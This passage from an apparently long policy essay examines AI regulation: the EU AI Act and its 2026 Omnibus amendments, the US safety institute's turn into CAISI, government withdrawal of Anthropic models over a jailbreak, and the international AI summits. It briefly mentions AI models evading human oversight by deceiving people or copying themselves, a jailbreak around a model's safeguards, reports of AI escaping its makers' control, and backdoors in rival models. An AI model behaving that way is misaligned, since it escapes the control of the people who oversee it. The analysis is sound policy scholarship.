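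Growth was not the only reason for the law. The European Commission also called the ecosystem of trust "a policy objective in itself". The EU had a legal reason to talk about markets, because it passed the Act mainly under Article 114 of its treaty, which lets it harmonise national laws so that the single market works. Officials would have had to mention the market even if they cared only about discrimination. The Commission could point to a real risk that national rules would diverge, since Denmark had just launched a prototype seal for data ethics and Malta a voluntary certificate for AI.

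The main risks the Commission identified in the white paper were breaches of fundamental rights, threats to physical safety and difficulty getting compensation for harm. It did not list mass death or loss of control over AI. Its examples included face-analysis software that made more errors with darker-skinned women and a self-driving car that misidentified an object on the road.

Researchers who worried about more advanced AI nevertheless supported the plan, partly on commercial grounds. The research institute GovAI argued in its *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that trustworthy technology would help European AI compete, and that accidents and misuse could destroy the trust the industry needed. The founders of the insurance company AIUC later made a similar argument about accidents.

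### The duties in the Act

The Act's first article, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 1*, gives several purposes for the law in one sentence. The law is meant to improve the internal market, support innovation, "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", and ensure a high level of protection for people's health, safety and rights. The sentence does not specify what should happen if protection reduces uptake.

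The duties that follow most directly from the white paper concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep records, design it so that a person can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. Most of these duties come from the 2019 guidelines, which recommended human oversight, robustness, good data governance and transparency but were not binding.

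Job applicants do not choose the software that ranks them, so these duties can raise adoption mainly by making employers more confident about buying it.

### The most capable models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. The Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The duties most relevant to catastrophic risk were therefore added late to a law the Commission had designed for other dangers.

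The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of this risk that overlap with AISI's research agenda, such as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", help with chemical or biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes, requires a "significant impact on the Union market", through a model's reach or through harm to such things as public health or security.

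The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is 100 times the threshold of 10^23 that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives for treating a model as general-purpose at all. A company with such a model has to:

- notify the Commission, including while the model is still in development
- evaluate the model by recognised methods, and attack it to find weaknesses
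- assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using it
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies
- protect the model and its computers from theft and attack

Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the legal text, which requires companies to test their models "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Companies can't meet this requirement by showing that customers feel confident. The article's duties still apply if a company releases its model as open source. Companies can follow a code of practice or show in another way that they comply.

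The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI has none of these powers. Under the EU's rules, the company must assess the risk of biological weapons whether or not customers would pay for the tests.

### The Digital Omnibus

The political mood changed soon after the Act became law in August 2024. A month later Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of restrictive, inconsistent regulation.

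In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The Commission explained on its help site for the Act that consultations throughout 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges".

The main one was missing standards. The Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, for example, but a technical standard has to describe how to measure and document accuracy. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's researchers report that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

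The Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only once it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, companies would then have had six months to comply for the listed uses and twelve months for products, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and Council dropped the link to standards and made the final deadlines the starting dates. Companies therefore know when the duties begin, but early standards can no longer bring them forward. For example, if the standards for recruitment software had been ready in January 2027, the proposal would have required its makers to comply by July, whereas the final law gives them until December.

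Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the Act as follows.

| Duty | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
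| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 | In force, but weaker |
| Ban on AI made for sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

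Firms used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Union also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so that AI which only adds convenience or efficiency to a product doesn't count unless its failure would endanger somebody. It moved machinery out of most of the Act and into its own safety law, which the Commission must bring up to a consistent standard by August 2028. It also simplified the paperwork for small and medium-sized firms.

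The delay could affect protection well beyond 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers later copies of the same model. The maker of a recruitment program that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the old dates, the program would have had to comply from the start. Many exemptions may not last, because software changes often, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But the EU's statement that it was simplifying the rules "without reducing the level of protection" is at best true of the level the law will eventually reach.

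### Why the frontier duties survived

The Omnibus did not change the duties for the most capable models. Its only change to the chapter containing those duties was that the Commission can no longer approve codes of practice by a formal legal act, though it must still publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The power to fine the developers of these models began on schedule, on 2 August 2026.

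The same law gave the AI Office more power over those developers' products. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems it can inspect companies' offices, order access and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The law requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the budget.

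The frontier duties probably survived for several reasons. They had applied for almost a year, so companies had already paid for some of the work. Few companies build such models and most of them are American, so cutting the duties would have saved little for the small European firms the Omnibus aimed to help. The official reasons for delay also fitted these duties poorly. The Commission supervises the models itself and doesn't need to wait for national authorities, and a code of practice fills much of the gap left by missing standards. The European Parliament's researchers point out that the code is not a full substitute, because only an official standard brings the presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one.

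The EU postponed the duties most relevant to trust in everyday AI and kept the least relevant ones, which is awkward for people who hope the adoption argument will protect work on catastrophic risk. The argument may still have helped earlier. National governments and the Parliament could add a chapter on dangerous models in 2023 because a bill on trustworthy AI was already in front of them, and a separate law on catastrophic risk might never have got that far.

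### Using growth against the rules

A law that politicians justify by growth is vulnerable if they later decide that it slows growth. Suppose a testing requirement costs companies €100 million a year, and a minister supports it because they expect greater trust to bring in €150 million of extra business. A new study then estimates the extra business at only €50 million. By the minister's reasoning, the requirement should be repealed, even if it also prevents an average of €500 million a year in harm, because the minister justified it only by growth. Someone who had defended it as a way to prevent harm could read the same study and still support the requirement.

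The Omnibus partly fits this description. Its first recital repeats the aim of promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI", and later recitals cite compliance costs, competitiveness and innovation as reasons to lighten the rules. The EU thus used the same goal to justify both the duties and their postponement. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Koever, 2026), an article on a German digital rights site, described the May deal as a loosening of industry's duties.

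Supporters of the changes can reply that the Commission was applying the argument properly. It had promised legal certainty in 2020, and companies can't be sure they comply with requirements when nobody has yet explained how to measure compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, described the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. On this view, a careful hospital would have put off buying a diagnostic tool in 2026 because its supplier couldn't show that it met the law, and the delay helped honest suppliers more than careless ones.

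Some survey evidence supports this. Just over half of the EU firms that had considered AI and rejected it cited unclear legal consequences. But that answer could also reflect worries about copyright, contracts or who pays when AI makes a mistake, so it can't be attributed to the Act alone. Britain has no equivalent law, and its firms also complained of unclear regulation, so removing rules doesn't necessarily make the law seem clear to firms.

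Delay doesn't make it clear either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side to Koever and thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels had only bought itself time. Most of the duties that a company finds too heavy in 2026 will be just as heavy in December 2027. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice, with a precedent for postponing.

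Delay is easiest to justify for the duties that depended on missing standards. It was reasonable not to enforce them in August 2026, though the EU could have limited the damage by requiring products sold in the meantime to comply later. Missing standards explain much less about why the EU weakened the duty on staff knowledge, which had already applied for more than a year. The EU's stated reason was the burden on firms, especially small ones, and one would expect this sort of change if a growth argument were weakening a safety rule.

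The white paper called trust an objective in itself, and the Act promised a high level of protection, so defenders of the rules could appeal to more than growth. This may be part of the reason the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties instead of abolishing them. In *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the ALFIE research project, Philip Haynes connects the changes to a debate about balancing innovation and competitiveness against public protection. Treating these goals as things to balance is more honest than the adoption argument in one respect, because it acknowledges that they can conflict.

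### European adoption since the Act

According to Eurostat, the share of EU firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 8 per cent in 2023 to 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. These figures don't show whether the AI Act contributed to the increase or slowed it.

The figures can't support either claim. Use was already rising before the Act took effect in August 2024, and the high-risk duties, which most firms would notice first, still haven't begun. Use has also risen fast in Britain, which is outside the EU. In 2025 the share of firms using AI was 42 per cent in Denmark but about 5 per cent in Romania. Both countries have the same AI Act, so skills, wealth and the mix of industries probably matter far more than the law.

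The totals could also hide a real effect of the Act. Firms might have avoided AI for recruitment or credit because they expected strict rules, while using it more to write emails. The overall share would then keep rising even if the Act had stopped every firm from buying AI for recruitment.

The delay makes a better test possible, if somebody collects the data. Suppose the share of firms using AI for recruitment grew by 2 percentage points in the year before the delay and grows by 4 in the year after, while the share using writing tools grows by 5 points in both years. That would suggest the approaching duties had been slowing the adoption of recruitment software. If adoption of writing tools sped up as well, cheaper or better AI would be a likelier explanation. The test would be imperfect because firms had known since November 2025 that a delay was likely, and some may have bought early.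 It also couldn't show that job applicants had come to trust the software.

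## The United States: from safety institute to standards centre

The American government renamed its AI safety institute in June 2025, four months after Britain did. The new name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropped the word "safety", and the Commerce Secretary no longer claimed that the body's work would make people trust AI. A year later the government forced two of the world's most capable AI models off the market, citing national security, and CAISI had little influence on the decision.

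### The original institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute after President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, placing it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. The department wanted the institute to help write standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, develop standards for authenticating AI-made content, and give researchers places to study new risks and address known ones. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the institute's job as defining AI systems' risks and offering guidance on reducing them.

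The institute was small. According to the timeline in EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, it had a budget of $10 million in March 2024 and a consortium of more than 200 members. That August it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, and in November it published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart. The companies took part voluntarily. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, presented such work as the first step towards trust, adoption and innovation.

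### The new name and the six tasks

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the following month Vice President JD Vance criticised the emphasis on AI safety at the Paris summit. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute's planned new name still included "safety", and that an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word.

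In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was odd because the institute had no power to regulate. He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards", so he apparently objected to using national security to justify rules, but not to justify testing.

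The department gave CAISI six tasks, which compare with the earlier remit as follows.

| Area | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons | Kept, but narrower |
| Guidance | Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, but narrower |
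| AI-made content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed | Dropped |
| Known harms of AI | Places for researchers to address them | Not listed | Dropped |
| Other governments | Joint testing with Britain | Guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensuring US dominance of AI standards | Redirected |
| Rivals' AI | Not listed | Studying its abilities, its spread, and any hidden backdoors or foreign influence | Added |
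| Industry | A consortium | Serving as companies' main point of contact in government | Expanded |

CAISI also had to coordinate its tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

Lutnick did not mention trust. Adoption appears in the six tasks only where CAISI is told to monitor the adoption of foreign AI systems. The administration had thus kept most of the testing but dropped Raimondo's reason for it. As in Britain, tests for weapons and cyber-attacks continued after the institute was renamed, while other work ended. National security is the most likely explanation in both countries.

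The word "demonstrable" could be a problem for work on loss of control. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by watching it find some. Evidence that a future model might escape human oversight consists mostly of early signs in artificial settings, and a cautious official could decide that these don't demonstrate a risk. But the department's list was only a set of examples, and CAISI kept people who understand the problem, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

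Many observers thought little had changed. FedScoop, which covers government technology, judged that the body's main role was largely the same. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson wanted the testing to continue, so he had good reason to stress continuity in public. The body's list of tasks mostly supports him, but its international work had changed a great deal. Staff who had built common tests with other governments were now supposed to help resist those governments' rules.

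### Distrust in the AI Action Plan

The adoption argument reappeared seven weeks later in the White House's plan for AI. The administration wrote that the bottleneck was now "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations, and no longer the supply of AI tools (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It blamed this partly on distrust or poor understanding of AI, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks.

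This is a qualified version of the adoption argument. The administration blamed slow adoption on existing rules as well as missing standards, without estimating how much each mattered. Its remedy was a "try-first" culture. Regulators would create places where firms could quickly deploy AI tools and share the results, and NIST would bring people together to develop national standards for fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. NIST would also measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks, which would test the productivity gains that supporters of the adoption argument usually assume.

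A hospital might well buy more AI if it had a good standard for diagnostic software. Letting people try AI first reverses the usual argument that trust leads to adoption, because trust then comes from use. Neither approach has much to do with catastrophic risk.

The part of the plan on interpretability, control and robustness is closer to what safety researchers want. The administration acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes models hard to predict and advanced AI difficult to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. It proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation, and a contest for academics to look for weaknesses in AI systems.

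Here the adoption argument concerns military use of AI. A general who won't put an unpredictable model in charge of a drone has a sound reason for distrust, which research that made the model predictable would remove and advertising would not. Such research might also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. But it could lead armed forces to hand over decisions they would otherwise have kept, so the net effect on safety depends on whether the research works as well as its users believe.

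The administration also called for an "evaluations ecosystem", in which NIST and CAISI would publish guidelines for federal agencies that want to test AI themselves, CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year, and the government would pay for places to try out AI in realistic conditions. The stated purpose was to measure reliability and performance, especially in regulated industries. One result seems to be the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST launched in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Keeping the data unpublished presumably makes it harder for a model to score well by having seen the answers in training.

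The administration justified its measures against the most dangerous uses of AI by the danger alone, without appealing to adoption. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks of cyber-attacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it asked CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for these risks. One of the plan's firmest safety rules would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan called for enforcing this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

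### What safety advocates got

The plan kept several measures that safety advocates had long asked for: testing of frontier models by government experts, research on interpretability and control, a better science of evaluation, preparation for AI incidents, and screening of DNA orders. The administration did not commit a specific amount of funding to any of them.

The plan kept no legal duties for AI developers, and nothing in it requires a company to test a model, report a danger or hold back a release. The administration ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations to make sure they did not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden" innovation, and it wanted to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Both steps would weaken other ways of making companies take care. The administration also told NIST to delete references to misinformation and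 diversity from its guidance on AI risk, much as Britain had dropped bias from AISI's work.

The plan does not include loss of control among the risks it describes. It uses the word "alignment", but in an instruction to CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points.

Advocates were nevertheless fairly pleased. LawAI, an institute that studies how law applies to AI, welcomed the passages on interpretability and control, the plan for evaluations, and the role for CAISI in setting standards. It expected the three interpretability proposals to be useful for frontier AI security. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said investment in interpretability, control and robustness was "at the heart" of the plan. It criticised the threat to states' funding and the demand that the government buy only "objective"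 language models, mainly because they could split Republicans from Democrats.

"At the heart" overstates the place of interpretability research, which takes up a few paragraphs of a plan that is mostly about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. But praise was a reasonable tactic for a group that wanted officials to carry out those paragraphs, and an administration hostile to the word "safety" might easily have left them out. The growth argument, helped by the military one, probably contributed to their inclusion. It got advocates promises of research, but not binding rules on developers.

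### A voluntary framework

The administration became more worried about frontier AI in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In May, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

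Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
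3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences before everyone else gets the model.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. As worded, the order would not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking, even if the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The test also excludes loss of control unless it involves hacking.

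The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the order mostly extended what companies were already doing with CAISI to more agencies. The legal site Just Security pointed out that a compulsory system would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, and that Trump had invoked no existing law for one.

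### Two models disappear and a third waits

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a version of the same model that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

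Anthropic said the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig's legal note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm's lawyers knew of no similar earlier case. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

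On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wrote that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The government cleared the model for wide release around 8 July.

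OpenAI had agreed to the limit, but a competitor had just lost two products. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argued that the export controls implicitly threatened every future developer, so the framework was voluntary "in name only". Critics on the right agreed. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer recalled arguing, when Trump signed the order, that it would in practice create an involuntary licensing system.

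### National security was the reason

The government justified these steps on national security grounds. National security is the only ground for its directive to Anthropic that the company or officials made public. The June order mentions adoption only once, in a list of Trump's achievements. The rest of the order is about defending networks, finding and repairing software flaws, and prosecuting hackers. It does encourage some use of AI by aiming to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but the purpose is to protect them from attack.

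The steps reduced adoption in the short run, since every customer lost access to Fable and Mythos for almost three weeks. RANE's analysts warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A foreign bank choosing an AI supplier would now have to consider that the US government might suddenly cut off an American model.

A supporter of the adoption argument could reply that an AI-assisted attack on hospitals would put people off AI far more than three weeks without one model. That may be true, but this argument is not in the order, and the government's secrecy about the framework makes it hard to believe that the aim was to win public trust. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes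 voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still secret in September.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. The last point matters to Britain because AISI relies on American companies' goodwill to test their models before release.

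Some secrecy is sensible, because a public description of exactly how the NSA tests a model's hacking abilities could help hackers or help a developer prepare a model for the test. But the government could publish who decides, on what grounds and with what right of appeal without revealing how the tests work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asked for verifiable evidence so that people would not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith.

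The secrecy also makes it harder to rule out a third explanation, that officials were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic for months over the company's limits on military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised this suspicion, and so did Conner, though he allowed that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. The dispute can't explain everything, because the government also held back an OpenAI model, and OpenAI had agreed to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems. Officials could easily have been motivated by both fear of hacking and dislike of Anthropic.

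### CAISI on the sidelines

The order does not name CAISI, and officials only had to consult the Commerce Secretary on these decisions, through the director of NIST. On paper, CAISI was the obvious body to advise them, because it had agreements with the companies, experienced testers and an explicit task of testing frontier models for cyber risks.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decisions on Anthropic and GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the withdrawal, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome depended more on a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. CAISI's tests may still have shaped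 what some of them believed about the danger, but outsiders can't easily tell.

The White House had already weakened CAISI that spring. In April it removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal.

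Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued mostly on the grounds of innovation and competition with China, and praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that American businesses could avoid them. This is an unusual version of the adoption argument, in which testing promotes American AI by giving people reasons to distrust its rivals. It gives a government much less reason to publish bad news about American models than about Chinese ones.

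CAISI also has a small budget, which Transformer puts at about $15 million for 2026, including $5 million that is one year's share of a loan from a government technology fund. Britain's AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 each list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but on the public record AISI did more to make these American models safer.

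Some members of Congress want to strengthen the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and require frontier companies to have a licensed outside auditor, but would not require them to follow the auditor's advice. Lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to another department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

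That discussion is awkward for the adoption argument because it began after a scare. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that awareness of cyber risks and the chaotic response to Mythos had prompted it, and that Congress might suddenly want a much stronger CAISI if "some scary thing happens". If Bullock is right, alarm about one model improved CAISI's prospects in Congress more than two years of promises that testing would speed adoption.

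### "Super intelligence" and self-policing

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* introduces the centre with Lutnick's 2025 description, but replaces "AI" with "SI". Many safety researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, and some of them fear it could end human control. Trump's officials adopted the term to celebrate the technology's promise.

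Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on the same day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

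CAISI would be a natural choice for that job, but in November it still had no permanent leader and was publishing no research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the centre could gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Events in June give some support to both views, since the centre had little say while it was further from the White House, and White House officials stopped it from publishing.

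## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

A summit declaration has to satisfy every government that signs it, so it is a fair record of what they are willing to say together. Governments agreed on four AI declarations between November 2023 and February 2026. In the first, 28 countries and the European Union warned of catastrophic harm. The fourth, endorsed by 87 countries, is about spreading AI's benefits and does not contain the word "risk".

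### Bletchley Park

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The aim was "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", as the UK government wrote in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

The countries attending included China and the United States. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". EU lawmakers used the same phrase in the preamble to the AI Act, so at least some of the wording seems to have entered law.

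The Bletchley Declaration said little about growth. It welcomed efforts to promote "inclusive economic growth" and public trust in AI, and it favoured a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to rules. It also said that AI should be safe if the world is to realise its opportunities, but it based its case for international cooperation on AI's dangers.

They promised little beyond studying the risks together, developing national policies and meeting again. No attendee refused, and New Zealand joined a year later.

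### Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit in May 2024 and gave it three goals: safety, innovation and inclusivity. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which does not describe any severe risk.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU warned of two severe risks in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). A model might give meaningful help to "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. This description of loss of control is more precise than the one at Bletchley.

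The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The UK government led its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, with this plan.

In the same statement, the ministers supported AI adoption in manufacturing, logistics and finance to raise productivity. They discussed this under innovation and did not claim that safety work would bring it about. The Seoul statement shows that governments can discuss growth and catastrophic risk in one document.

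MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but was not part of the agreements. Brazil and Ireland, which attended the Bletchley summit, are also missing from the ministers' list, though that doesn't show that they refused.

### Paris

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Tech Policy Press lists the summit's main themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, openness and trust, and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

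The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has no passage on severe risk and does not mention the thresholds. The signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risks they promised to address were those to "information integrity". They came close to the adoption argument, writing that the benefits of AI for "our economies and societies" depend on "advancing Trust and Safety".

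Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, attended the Paris summit and described it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Participants hurriedly organised meetings in hotels around Paris to discuss companies' safety frameworks and new security threats. The summit's organisers relegated discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room. Speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards, and also said little about the harms AI was already doing.

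#### Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He promised "pro-growth policies", warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and told foreign governments not to put more pressure on American technology companies. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by reliable power plants and chip factories.

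Vance disagreed with the adoption argument that distrust holds AI back. He blamed rules and a shortage of electricity. When he spoke of trust, he meant trust between America and its partners, which he thought would come from international rules that encourage AI instead of strangling it.

He also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. The question is fair, and Schumpeter's line about brakes raises it too. But answering it doesn't settle whether a rule is needed, because a testing requirement can both protect the leading firms and prevent a disaster.

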